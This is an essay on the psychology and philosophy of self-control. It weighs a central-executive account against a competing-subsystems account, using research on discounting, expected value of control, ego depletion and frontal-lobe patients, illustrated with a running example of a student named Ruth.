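Many theorists treat self-control as a top-down process in which a person's goals restrain their impulses. In the philosophical paper *Attention and self-control*, Koi (2026) argues that nobody can restrain an impulse until its conflict with what they are doing has registered, and that people do not choose when this happens. In one example, an academic means to write first and browse the web afterwards, but opens her laptop and finds herself online. She never got as far as using her willpower, so it did not fail. Another academic registers too many conflicts. She thinks of the dishes, then of an email, and has to decide in favour of writing each time, until eventually she gives in to a distraction.

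According to Koi, the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects conflict together with a network that turns attention to anything surprising or prominent, such as a fire alarm. Koi argues that a feeling of uncertainty prompts even deliberate searches for conflict, as when Ruth asks herself what she has forgotten, and that Ruth can't choose what then comes to mind.

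In other words, self-control starts with something that happens to a person. That seems right, but it may matter less than it first appears. Someone has to call the fire brigade, but we still say that the brigade put out the fire. Koi accepts that top-down control plays a part, and that a person's current task helps determine what registers as a conflict. For example, if Ruth had no degree in mind, the contractor's offer would not conflict with anything.

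Hommel and Wiers, in *Towards a Unitary Approach to Human Action Control*, reject the division between willed and automatic action. In tasks like the Stroop test, irrelevant information has less influence, or none, when people have a large incentive or have just dealt with a similar conflict, although psychologists often take the Stroop effect as proof that reading is automatic. People also normally respond faster when the correct response is on the same side as the stimulus, but this advantage disappears if they don't learn which response to make until after the stimulus has appeared, which suggests that the supposedly automatic process needs an intention to set it up.

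They also dispute the argument that long-term aims need a special mechanism to protect them. Actions usually emerge from competition between options, and they see no reason why a goal that spans years should need a different mechanism from one that spans seconds. This fairly challenges the claim that only an executive can connect Ruth's evenings to her degree. But their evidence also poses a problem for the subsystem hypothesis. If a person's intentions affect processes as simple as reading a word, those processes are less independent than a society of separate agents would suggest.

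### Goals, shards and subagents

Huang and Bargh (2014), in *The Selfish Goal*, make each goal a subsystem. As genes can spread without benefiting the animals that carry them, so, on their model, an active goal steers a person towards its own completion whether or not that serves the person overall. They derive four principles from this:

- Goals can guide behaviour without the person's awareness or control. (Whether experiments on unconscious goal pursuit replicate is a separate question.)
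- The most active goal reshapes what the person notices and does to suit itself.
- Conscious and unconscious pursuit have a similar structure, because the first evolved from the second.
- A person's behaviour over time will look inconsistent as different goals take their turns.

If Ruth stays up until four perfecting a lab report to beat a classmate and then sleeps through a test, Huang and Bargh's model explains both. It is much less useful for explaining how she graduated. In their model, subsystems can pursue goals, but goals pursued without regard to one another should produce incoherent behavior, as their last principle implies. The subsystem hypothesis also needs to explain how the parts come to work together.

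Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is one distributed account of human goal-directedness. DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) takes from it the claims that values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, and that rewarding or punishing events strengthen or weaken them. A *shard* is one such influence. Ruth may have one that becomes active when she sees a marked script, because good marks used to bring praise, and another that becomes active when she is with classmates. On this theory, she has no single ranking of outcomes that applies in every context.

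On this view, coherence comes in degrees. One reader of the essay suggests that coherence grows as shards interfere less with one another, and that people tend to resolve explicit conflicts among things they care about a lot. Turner, whom the essay quotes, compares utility to a measuring stick. Someone who values both dogs and diamonds can use it to avoid wasting money that could have bought more of either, without applying one formula to every choice.

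*Contra “Strong Coherence”* observes that fear, play, friendship and love helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, yet people value them for their own sake. This is good evidence that evolution produced many partial values instead of one overall goal. It is weaker evidence for shard theory, which concerns what people learn in a lifetime. The essay describes its claims as low-confidence speculation. A conflict between values is explicit only if the person has noticed it, so a central executive may help resolve it.

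The most detailed version of the distributed view is Kaj Sotala's *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019). Sotala argues that calling a person an agent is a simplification that works until a detail it leaves out affects their behaviour. He replaces the single agent with *subagents*, parts of the mind with their own goals and beliefs. He allows that subagents may be more passive than little people would be, such as sets of beliefs that one system consults in turn.

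*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* combines subagents with the bidding model. The strength of a subagent's bid reflects how likely it thinks an action is to be the best one, and the mind gives more weight to subagents with graver concerns. Suppose Ruth wants to ask a question in a lecture. The subagent that wants to understand the material is 90 per cent sure that she should ask, and has a weight of 2, so its weighted bid is 1.8. Another subagent, formed after classmates laughed at her at school, is only 30 per cent sure that she should keep quiet, but has a weight of 10, so its weighted bid is 3 and she keeps quiet. The result is roughly what an expected utility calculation would give, although no part of her has made one.

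Sotala calls the second kind of subagent a *protector*, a term from a school of psychotherapy, and gives a hypothetical example of how a person can accumulate several. Eric learned as a child that disagreeing was unsafe, so one protector makes him say yes to everyone. As an adult he takes on too much as a result, and develops a second protector that keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Each new protector compensates for problems the previous one caused, and Sotala thinks this works tolerably well for most people. Under severe stress, or in surroundings very different from those in which they formed, the protectors can trigger one another until the person is barely able to plan.

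This account is problematic because it can explain nearly anything. If Eric had grown assertive, we could have posited a subagent for that too. Sotala says that a person's behaviour may be coherent even when it feels incoherent, because a protector is averting a danger the person doesn't know about. That may be true of some people, but to test it we would need a way to detect protectors independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The bidding model is easier to test, because neuroscientists can record from the basal ganglia.

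### What more capable subsystems would add

If subsystems of this general kind are old and widespread, the subsystem hypothesis needs to explain why people are so much more coherent than other animals. The proposed explanation is that human subsystems are more capable, which could mean three things.

The first is better prediction. A rat may learn to fear a place where it received a shock, but Ruth's dread of having to tell her father she quit can keep her working toward her degree months before anything unpleasant happens.

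Another is giving more weight to future rewards. Suppose that graduating is worth 100 units to Ruth and is a year away, and that the contractor's job is worth 50 units now. If the subsystem that values the degree counts a reward a year away at 40 per cent of its full worth, its bid is 40, and she takes the job. If it counts the reward at 80 per cent, its bid is 80, and she stays. In both cases the higher bid wins, without anything overriding it.

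The third is a richer set of learned values. People learn to care about being reliable, meeting a profession's standards, and not being the sort of person who drops out. Most of these values would push Ruth toward finishing the degree, so her behavior can stay coherent even on days when one of them is weak.

The executive's defenders could again reply that the executive imagines these future events, and they have a point when the prediction takes deliberate thought. But Ruth can feel a twinge of dread at the contractor's message before she has thought about her father at all. If twinges like that mostly guide her behavior, then it is mostly guided by past learning, even if that learning once involved some imagining.

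### Keeping a plan for years

The main objection to the subsystem hypothesis is that bids change by the hour, whereas Ruth's plan lasted four years, and leaving had to win only once to end it. If leaving had an independent one-in-ten chance of winning on each of twenty occasions during the degree, her probability of graduating would have been 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 12 per cent. If the chance were one in a hundred, her probability of graduating would have been about 82 per cent. So the hypothesis needs something that makes leaving very unlikely to win, even on bad days.

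Learned values for distant outcomes partly explain how people stay with a goal, since they strengthen the tendency to continue on every occasion. But tiredness or illness could still outweigh them, and people tend to switch their preference to a smaller reward when it is close at hand. Some theorists treat this reversal as a problem for present and future selves to bargain over.

The next reply is that choosing a goal changes the contest that follows. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews evidence that people stick to goals merely because they have chosen them. In one experiment, adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who learned afterwards tended to keep to their choice, though they had not yet put anything into it. A dislike of wasting what they have already put in therefore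 can't fully explain why people stick to their goals.

In another experiment, people worked step by step towards a goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives changed. They should sometimes have switched, but as they progressed they paid less attention to the alternatives, while still responding to bad news about their own goal. The most committed people were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. If real life works the same way, Ruth was more likely to give up her degree because her second year was tedious than because of the contractor's money.

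Holton and colleagues suggest three benefits of such stubbornness. It saves the effort of constantly reconsidering, shields a goal from passing temptations because people hardly notice them, and provides rewards along the way when the real benefit is too remote or abstract to guide action. They borrow the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's example of people who take up a game for exercise or company but simply want to win once it starts. Similarly, Ruth may have gone to university for a career and spent most evenings just wanting to solve the problem sheet.

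Too much commitment would also be a problem. In Rubicon models, people stop comparing goals once they have chosen one and start carrying it out, but the simplest version can't explain how anyone gives up. Holton and colleagues propose that people check progress on the current goal against a threshold, much as a foraging animal leaves a patch when it yields less food than the local average. On this account, Ruth can quit a hopeless degree without reconsidering her choice every time someone offers her a job.

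Both sides can cite this research. Holton and colleagues define a goal as a mental representation of a desired outcome that guides sustained behaviour, which sounds like something a central executive would hold. But they also mention a study in which people tended to choose goals by *model-free* control, which relies on values stored from past rewards, and then pursue them by *model-based* control, which simulates the outcomes of actions. If that is typical, people mostly plan how to reach goals that other processes have chosen. However, this research uses laboratory tasks, which take far less time than a goal such as earning a degree.

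A person's surroundings also do much to keep them pursuing a goal. Holton and colleagues note that dropping plans that involve other people has serious drawbacks. Once you have asked your housemate to pick up the pasta for tonight's lasagne, changing your mind wastes her trip and makes her less likely to help next time. Koi gives the example of a student who works in the library, away from the laundry and the games console. Ruth had a timetable, a lab partner and a father who asked about her marks. Each of these would have kept the bid for continuing her degree high, even on days when she gave it little thought.

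A supporter of the executive hypothesis can answer that somebody had to choose the library. Koi counts choosing a situation as a top-down strategy, though Ruth did not choose her father or the timetable the university set. Surroundings are also least dependable in a crisis. Glandular fever, for example, would have kept her from the library, the lectures and the lab.

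## Whether self-control means overriding drives

Supporters of both hypotheses agree that Ruth turned the contractor down, but they explain her refusal differently. On the executive hypothesis, a drive was about to make her take the money, and her executive stopped it. On the subsystem hypothesis, her drive to stay was stronger than her drive to leave, so nothing had to be stopped. Psychologists have studied thousands of people resisting temptation or giving in to it, and some of their evidence bears on which description is right.

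### When control is worth its cost

An executive that can override drives still needs some way to settle when to do so. Sripada's answer was an unconscious estimate of whether control is worth the effort. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, set out that estimate as an equation. In their theory, a control signal has an identity (which task to support) and an intensity (how strongly to support it). The brain works out the expected value of control, or EVC, for each signal it might send:

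EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

For each signal it could send, the brain multiplies each possible outcome's probability by its value, adds up the results, and subtracts a penalty that rises with the signal's intensity. It then sends the signal with the highest total.

Suppose Ruth has a dull problem sheet to finish and her phone is beside her. Suppose also that finishing is worth 20 units on an ordinary evening and 60 the evening before an exam, and that not finishing is worth nothing.

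| Strength of control | Chance of finishing | Cost | EVC, ordinary evening | EVC, exam tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 5 | 7 | 31 |
| Strong | 0.8 | 12 | 4 | 36 |

On the ordinary evening, she exerts moderate control and has a fair chance of ending up on her phone. Strong control would also give a net gain, since 0.8 × 20 is 16 and 12 is subtracted for exerting it, but moderate control gives a larger one. With an exam the next day, strong control gives the larger net gain.

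A second equation takes distant aims into account. It defines the value of an outcome as its immediate reward plus γ times the highest EVC available afterwards, where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. Finishing the sheet might give Ruth 2 units of satisfaction and leave her in a position where the best use of control is worth 20. If γ is 0.9, finishing is worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 units, so a tedious sheet can get nearly all its value from the degree.

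There is good evidence that people prefer to avoid exerting control. Shenhav and colleagues cite experiments in which people avoided tasks that demanded it, even when this meant giving up some reward. The expected benefits also matter. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* reports two studies in which people performed best when they expected a larger reward and also expected their effort to affect whether they got it. The type of incentive also changes the type of control. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* describes findings that people tend to speed up when good performance earns a reward, and to slow down and take care when mistakes bring a penalty.

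But researchers can read too much control into such data. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* accepts that people control some aspects of their decisions but disputes the evidence for one newly proposed mechanism.

So the theory allows for overrides and explains why people don't always carry them out. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* recommends it as a way to explain the control of habits without positing a homunculus. But Ruth's executive would have let her take the job if the degree had been worth less to her. Shenhav and colleagues propose that the signal is chosen in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, part of the region that Koi says detects conflict. On their account, this area receives information about value from other regions, such as the orbitofrontal and insular cortex, rather than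 producing it. The theory therefore leaves open what made the degree valuable.

### Where the values come from

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the values come from innate drives. In his model, the cortex generates a thought, which can be anything from a memory to a career plan. A large set of learned predictors then estimates what the thought leads to, such as a sweet taste or pain. Genetically fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem use these estimates to rate the thought as good or bad, sometimes by simply accepting a learned guess. If the thought is rated good, it persists and can direct action; otherwise another thought replaces it. The same circuits rate both Ruth's plan to graduate and her wish for chips.

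Byrnes applies this to someone on hunger strike for political freedom. He argues that the striker's hunger and his wish for freedom both come from innate drives, though the striker may say that hunger is an urge and the wish for freedom comes from reason. If we keep asking why the striker cares about freedom, and why he cares about each reason he gives, we eventually reach something that just feels good or bad. Byrnes thinks only an innate drive could supply that feeling. He also argues that if programmers fix a game-playing AI's reward at zero, it will act at random forever and never start to pursue a cause.

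Byrnes accepts that the two urges are not evenly matched. The wish for freedom can lead the striker to plan ahead, for example by announcing the strike publicly so that he would be ashamed to stop. Hunger rarely leads to plans of that kind. Byrnes thinks this is because people can't plan to bind themselves without thinking about themselves, which tends to make them think of how others see them and so brings in pride. He presents this as his current opinion, not as settled neuroscience.

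Some philosophers hold that reflection supplies aims of its own. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that a person can acquire a desire by recognising a reason. If Ruth learns that she will need statistics next year, she may come to want to study it now. Nagel thought that her recognition of the future need could explain the new desire without any earlier desire. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), argued that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and that having the impulse is not enough to answer that question.

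Byrnes would ask why a need Ruth will have next year motivates her now, since it is only a fact about the future until something makes it matter to her. Nagel could answer that the chain of questions may just as well end in a judgment as in a feeling. The zero-reward program can't settle this, because the dispute is partly about whether people are built like that program. Still, it seems more likely that drives come first. We know that brains have circuits that make food and company matter to an animal, but nobody has identified a process by which a judgment could motivate someone without such circuits.

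But drives don't determine most of a person's aims. Ruth's wish for approval could have led her into medicine or the army. Learned aims can also become independent of the drive that trained them. Byrnes recalls that when he first had a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter. After enough repetitions, he would reach for it without knowing why, because the reaching had become attractive in itself. A liking for solving engineering problems could stop depending on a father's praise in much the same way.

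So Byrnes's view, if correct, rules out a planner whose motives are independent of drives, but it still allows overrides. If Ruth's plan makes her delete a message accepting the job, that is an override even if pride motivates the plan.

### Bargaining with later choices

The psychiatrist George Ainslie offers an account of willpower in which nothing has to prevent the tempting action. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, starts from the finding that people and other animals discount delayed rewards along a hyperbolic curve:

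V = A/(1 + kD)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay, *k* measures impatience, and *V* is what the reward is worth now. Suppose Ruth can have £50 today or £100 in five days, and she is very impatient, with a *k* of 0.25 a day. The £100 is worth £100/(1 + 0.25 × 5) ≈ £44 to her now, so she takes the £50.

If both payments were ten days further off, she would choose the £100, because the £50 would be worth 50/3.5 = 14.3 and the £100 would be worth 100/4.75 = 21.1. She would plan to wait, and then change her mind as the £50 came close. Foxall contrasts this with exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same proportion each day. Someone who discounts exponentially never reverses her preference simply because time passes.

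Now suppose Ruth will face the same choice three times, at intervals of ten days, and judges all three together.

| Policy | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Total value now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take £50 at once | 50 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 72.6 |
| Always wait five days for £100 | 44.4 | 21.1 | 13.8 | 79.3 |

Ruth now chooses to wait because the later choices have added more to the value of waiting than to the value of taking the quick money. She is as impatient as before and wants the quick money just as much, so she shows self-control without overriding a drive. Judging the choices together would not have helped an exponential discounter, because discounting would shrink both options in each later pair by the same proportion, and the same option would win every time.

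An even better option for Ruth, though, is to take the £50 today and wait on the two later occasions, which is worth about 85. A dieter who plans to start tomorrow reasons the same way. Ainslie's solution is that people treat the present choice as a test case. If Ruth takes the £50 today, she has reason to expect she will take it next time too. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Here the players are the same person at different times, and one lapse damages the trust between them.

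In the example, an isolated lapse gains Ruth about 5.6 units. If it leads her to lapse on both later occasions, she loses about 12.2. Assuming she will lapse on both or on neither, waiting is the better choice only if a lapse today would raise the chance of later lapses by more than about 45 percentage points. That is a large effect for one choice to have, which may be why resolutions are fragile. If Ruth can persuade herself that her birthday doesn't count, she can take the £50 and still expect to wait on later occasions.

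Ainslie cites an experiment that gave alcoholic volunteers either alcoholic punch or a placebo that tasted the same. Their craving was caused by the belief that they had drunk alcohol rather than by the alcohol itself. This fits his theory, since someone who thinks she has lapsed should expect to lapse again. But an expectation of alcohol could also trigger craving by simple association, without any bargain between present and future selves.

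A more direct test is whether people become more patient when they choose for a whole series. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) asked 252 adults to choose between hypothetical payments of $500 starting at once and $1,000 starting later. The money came as a single sum or in three or nine instalments. They kept the totals the same because people discount large sums less steeply, which could otherwise have explained the result. People accepted longer delays when there were more instalments. The hyperbolic formula predicted their choices fairly well on average, though a stricter statistical test could not confirm that predictions and choices matched.

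However, one decision in that experiment fixed the whole series, whereas Ruth can change her mind each time. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* reviews two experiments closer to her situation. Participants made a new choice each time, but the experimenters suggested to some of them that their first choice would probably predict the rest. These participants became more patient, so seeing a choice as a precedent seems to help. However, their patience increased less than that of participants whose first choice was binding.

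Hyperbolic discounting also fails to describe some lapses. In the Brains Blog roundtable, Nora Heinzelmann considers a child who can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. The child waits for a while and then eats the one. This is odd on a simple discounting model, because the second marshmallow should have grown more attractive as it got closer. Perhaps the child became less sure that it was coming, or attention to the first one wore her down. Heinzelmann also notes that the theory cannot account for someone who orders dessert while sincerely judging that she should not, since it treats what people choose as what they prefer.

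Critics dispute whether resolve is as easy as the arithmetic suggests. Ainslie distinguishes resolve from suppression, in which a person keeps her attention off the temptation, and thinks only suppression has to take effort. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction but argue that all resolve takes effort. In their view, the apparent exceptions are habits formed through earlier resolve.

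Ainslie says that his mechanism needs no separate faculty of will. But Ruth has to see the contractor's offer as one of a series, which is harder when the money is in front of her. An executive could help by keeping the other occasions in mind. It would then contribute to self-control by changing what she compares, and her choice would follow from how much she values each option.

### Dieters in the scanner

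Hare, Camerer and Rangel, in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, looked for this kind of influence in the brain. They scanned 37 dieters, 19 who showed good self-control in their food choices and 18 who didn't. The dieters rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. They then chose between each food and one they had rated neutral, knowing they would have to eat their choice from one of the trials.

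Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how much the dieters wanted each food, whether or not they used self-control. This activity reflected both taste and health in the successful dieters, but only taste in the others. When people refused a tasty but unhealthy food, activity rose in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. Hare and colleagues concluded that the dorsolateral region exerts self-control by adjusting the value signal in the ventromedial region.

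The executive may keep a dieter from eating cake by giving health more weight in the choice, so that the cake ends up with the lower value, rather than by blocking the urge once it arises. This resembles the Stroop model, in which the goal strengthens one pathway without acting on the other. Supporters of the executive hypothesis can still call this an override, since the dieter would otherwise have eaten the cake, while supporters of the subsystem hypothesis can point out that a single comparison of values determined the choice.

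A preregistered replication, *Can we have a second helping?*, again found that the value signal reflected both taste and health in people with good self-control and only taste in the others. But it did not find strong support for the role Hare and colleagues gave the dorsolateral area. This is a problem for the executive hypothesis because that area was the proposed controller.

Other brain-imaging studies have mixed results. Chen, He and colleagues (2018), in *Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control*, found that 41 female students showed stronger self-control over food when activity in the dorsolateral area was higher. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* linked both activity in the same area and its influence on the ventromedial area to how steeply people discount delayed rewards. *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively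 correlates with dietary self-control success* found that people with more brain activity while reinterpreting something emotional were also more successful at controlling what they ate, which suggests a skill that isn't specific to eating. But that study's food-choice results differed from earlier reports in several respects.

Two findings suggest that activity in the lateral frontal cortex, where the central executive is supposed to be, may be a sign of difficulty. Ainslie describes a study by Luo and colleagues, who disguised the same choice between a sooner and a later reward so that they could offer it repeatedly. Lateral frontal activity was often greater when people chose to wait, but mostly in those whose choices wavered. People with the steadiest preferences for waiting seemed to need it less. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory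 effects* suggests that the dorsolateral area may compensate when the ventromedial area keeps representing taste against the person's goal. This compensation can take extra time, and there is evidence that its effects fade once the person stops trying.

### Temptation outside the laboratory

In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues had 205 adults in Germany carry devices for a week. The devices signalled several times a day, and each time participants reported whether they were feeling a desire or had just felt one. They reported 7,827 desires, such as wanting to eat, sleep or check the internet. About half conflicted with another goal to some extent, and participants tried to resist roughly two in five.

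People acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they didn't resist but only about 17 per cent of those they did, so resistance seemed to work. This is the best everyday evidence for overrides, although people who gave in to a desire may be reluctant to report that they tried to resist it. People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported less conflict between their desires and their goals, and they resisted less often. They seemed to have less to override. If self-control consisted mainly of overrides, we would expect them to override more often, or at least to succeed where others failed.

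Habits might explain why. *More Than Resisting Temptation* (2015), by Brian Galla and Angela Duckworth, reports six studies with 2,274 participants. People with better self-control had stronger habits of exercising, sleeping regularly and eating healthy snacks, and these habits statistically accounted for much of why such behaviour took them less effort. In another of the studies, study habits helped to explain the link between students' self-control and both their grades and whether they stayed at college after the first year. Ruth's habit of going to the library at nine o'clock may have helped her degree more than turning down evenings out.

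These results are less decisive than they look. The questionnaire that many researchers use includes a question about trouble breaking bad habits, so self-control scores are bound to be somewhat related to habits. This kind of statistical analysis also can't show that the habits caused the good grades, since a student who likes her subject would probably have both.

In *What's So Great About Self-Control?*, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017) compared how temptation and effort relate to progress towards goals. They asked 159 students to name personal goals for the term, sampled their experiences over a week, and asked at the end of term how much progress they had made. Students who experienced more temptations reported less progress, and how much effort they put into resisting made no detectable difference. This favours the subsystem hypothesis, but people tend to exert effort when they are already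 struggling, which could hide any benefit it has. A student who resists five temptations and gives in to a sixth may still have done better than if she had not tried to resist.

### Does willpower run out?

Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1998) left hungry students alone with fresh chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. Some could eat the biscuits, and others had to eat only radishes. All of them then worked on unsolvable puzzles. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the biscuit eaters after about 19. Baumeister inferred that self-control draws on a limited store, and called its exhaustion *ego depletion*. For about fifteen years, many psychologists accepted this as the reason people fail to resist temptation.

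In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of the idea and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if we picked one person who had just used self-control and one who had not, the first would do worse on the next task about 67 per cent of the time. But journals had been more likely to publish successful experiments than failures, so Hagger and others organised a test that would avoid this bias. Twenty-three laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,141 people in 2016 and found an effect of 0.04, which lowers the 67 per cent to about 51. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021) tried again with 36 laboratories, 3,531 people and procedures that supporters of the theory had helped to choose, and found an effect of 0.06.

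There may be a small effect, and we can't infer the effect of a ten-hour shift from tasks that last a few minutes. But little evidence still supports the idea that resistance burns up a fuel. Mark Muraven and colleagues had already found in 2006 that people did worse on a task if they expected to need self-control later. The later task could not have used up any fuel, because they hadn't started it. They may have been saving their effort, as the expected value of control theory would predict.

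This result weakens the executive hypothesis less than people sometimes suppose, because a limit on how many tasks the executive can serve at once doesn't imply that use depletes it. The replications undermine a popular explanation of lapses, in which a person who overrides her drives all day has no capacity left to do so by evening. If Ruth gave up on a problem sheet at ten at night, it's more likely that continuing had stopped seeming worthwhile.

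### Tasks, questionnaires and lives

If people lead coherent lives by overriding their drives, those who are good at overriding a response in the laboratory should do better outside it. Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the Structure of Self-Regulation*, gave 522 adults 37 laboratory tasks and more than 20 questionnaires, all of which psychologists use to study self-control and related traits. Scores on the tasks were only weakly related to scores on the questionnaires. The questionnaires modestly predicted outcomes such as drinking, smoking and debt, while the tasks mostly did not. Blair Saunders and colleagues (2018) had similarly found, in more than 2,600 people, that self-reported self-control was almost unrelated to performance on tasks like the Stroop.

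Childhood self-control predicts much about adult life when other people rate it. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues (2011) studied about a thousand people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers and observers had rated their self-control between the ages of three and eleven, and the children later rated themselves. By the age of 32, 43 per cent of those in the lowest fifth for self-control had a criminal conviction, compared with 13 per cent of those in the highest fifth. Low scorers also had worse health and less money. Differences in intelligence and family background did not fully account for these results. In a separate group of British twins, the twin with poorer self-control at five was more likely to be smoking at twelve, so their shared upbringing can't be the whole explanation.

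The Dunedin study shows that self-control matters, but it can't show how it works. The raters noted behaviors like impulsive aggression, restlessness and giving up easily. A child who seldom loses her temper because she seldom gets angry would receive the same rating as one who is often furious and restrains herself, though only the second is overriding a drive.

The marshmallow test comes closer to observing restraint, since the child has to sit in front of the thing she wants. Jessica Sperber and colleagues (2024) followed up 702 people who had taken a version of it at age four and a half. How long they had waited poorly predicted their health, finances or behaviour at 26.

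### Two replies for the executive

Supporters of the executive hypothesis can answer that laboratory tasks measure individuals poorly. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) gave people several standard tasks twice, a few weeks apart. The correlations between first and second scores ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were surprisingly low. The researchers explain that psychologists adopt tasks that affect nearly everyone in the same way. Almost everybody shows the Stroop effect, so the Stroop task is bad for telling one person from another, though it works very well for studying people in general.

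Unreliable measures make a real correlation look smaller. If the true correlation between two traits is 0.5, and the measures have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, researchers should expect to observe about 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.28. That is a serious underestimate, but a study of several hundred people should still be able to distinguish it from zero. Eisenberg and colleagues also combined scores from many tasks, and the resulting measures were much more reliable but still predicted little about people's lives. So the reply that the tasks are unreliable weakens the evidence against the executive without removing it. Stanovich's argument that the tasks measure the wrong thing, because the examiner sets the goal, may be more promising.

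The other reply is that the executive is most effective before temptation arrives. In *A Stitch in Time*, Duckworth and colleagues (2016) asked some students to pursue a study goal for a week by changing their surroundings, such as by putting their phones out of sight, and asked others to use willpower when temptation arose. Students who changed their surroundings made better progress, apparently because they felt less tempted. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people could bind themselves in advance to an effortful or delayed option with a larger reward. They often did, and it helped them obtain that reward. They may have expected their willpower to fail. But giving up the easy option also removes the need to compare the hard one with it, which could make effort more attractive even to someone who expected to hold out.

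This reply explains why people with good self-control report so few struggles. It also changes the executive hypothesis by attributing self-control mostly to planning rather than to overriding drives. If Ruth plans ahead and leaves her phone at home, she has no later urge to override. The reply also needs evidence that people with good self-control do plan their surroundings, since they might instead have calmer drives or luckier circumstances. *The Fable of State Self-Control* (Inzlicht and Roberts, 2024) argues that psychologists have been wrong to equate the trait of self-control with momentary acts of self-control, because people high in the trait do not seem to perform those acts more often.

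Massin and Gauchot's view of habits gives the executive another role, in starting them. Ruth may have had to drag herself to the library in her first term, before her visits became a habit. A survey in her third year would miss this effort, because the habit it built would have made it unnecessary. One of Galla and Duckworth's studies offers some support for this view. Teenagers who reported better self-control before a five-day meditation retreat had stronger meditation habits three months later, and those habits helped them meet their practice goals. Researchers would need daily reports from the first weeks of a new habit to learn whether the teenagers had forced themselves to meditate or had simply found it easier to come back to it.

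## What brain damage and comparisons with other apes show

Suppose Ruth lost much of her central executive but kept her friends, fears, pride and routines. Nobody could run that experiment on purpose, but strokes, tumours and head injuries sometimes come close, because they can damage the frontal lobes of adults who already have careers, families and habits. Other apes are a rougher comparison, because they differ from people in much more than the strength of the executive.

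### Patients who use whatever is in front of them

In 1983 the neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who used whatever objects he gave them. If he set down a jug and a glass, they poured water and drank it. If he offered spectacles to a patient already wearing a pair, the patient put them on over the first. Lhermitte called this *utilisation behaviour*. He later took one patient to an apartment, where the man saw a bed, undressed and got in.

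These patients still had their skills, but the objects around them determined what they did. The supervisory model predicts this, since without supervision the most strongly activated schema runs. The patients might have used the objects the doctor held out because they thought he wanted them to. To check this, Tim Shallice and colleagues (1989) watched a patient while they gave him unrelated tests. He picked up and used nearby objects that nobody had drawn to his attention, so politeness can't be the whole explanation.

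This behaviour is some evidence against the subsystem hypothesis. If capable subsystems normally produce coherent conduct, people who lose the executive should stay mostly coherent, and getting into the nearest bed isn't coherent. But Lhermitte thought that the frontal lobes normally restrain the parietal lobes, which link action to what a person sees and touches. On that account, the damage weakened one competing subsystem and let another control behaviour. Utilisation behaviour is also rare, even among patients with frontal damage.

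### Errands and forgotten rules

Frontal patients far more often have trouble that a doctor could miss. Shallice and Burgess tested three patients with head injuries in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). In one test, the patients had 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks. In the other, they went to a shopping street to run errands, such as buying a brown loaf and finding the information they needed to send a postcard, while spending as little money as possible.

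All three patients had severe difficulty, typically because they spent too long on one task. Yet they scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other tests of frontal function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as causes. They argued that the patients could not revive an intention after a delay unless something around them reminded them of it. Ruth revives one without such a reminder when she remembers, halfway through a film, that her deferral form is due at midnight.

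The executive hypothesis did not easily explain what brings a long-term goal back to mind. These cases suggest that the brain can revive a goal without a prompt, and that someone can lose this ability while staying intelligent enough to make the plan. However, there were only three patients, and head injuries often tear connections across the brain, so it's hard to say what the damage removed.

In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) investigated a related failure, *goal neglect*, in which a person understands and remembers a requirement but disregards it. *Binet's Error* describes the task that John Duncan devised to produce it. Letters and digits appear in pairs, in quick succession. The person has to report the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and switch sides when a particular cue appears. Some people keep reporting the same side, although the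 researchers have made sure that they know the rule. It feels to them as though the rule had slipped their mind.

So a goal can be in someone's memory and have no effect on what she does. In the toy version of the Stroop task, for example, the half-forgotten goal was too weak to change the response. Goal neglect is good evidence that people need a process to make their goals effective, as the executive hypothesis holds.

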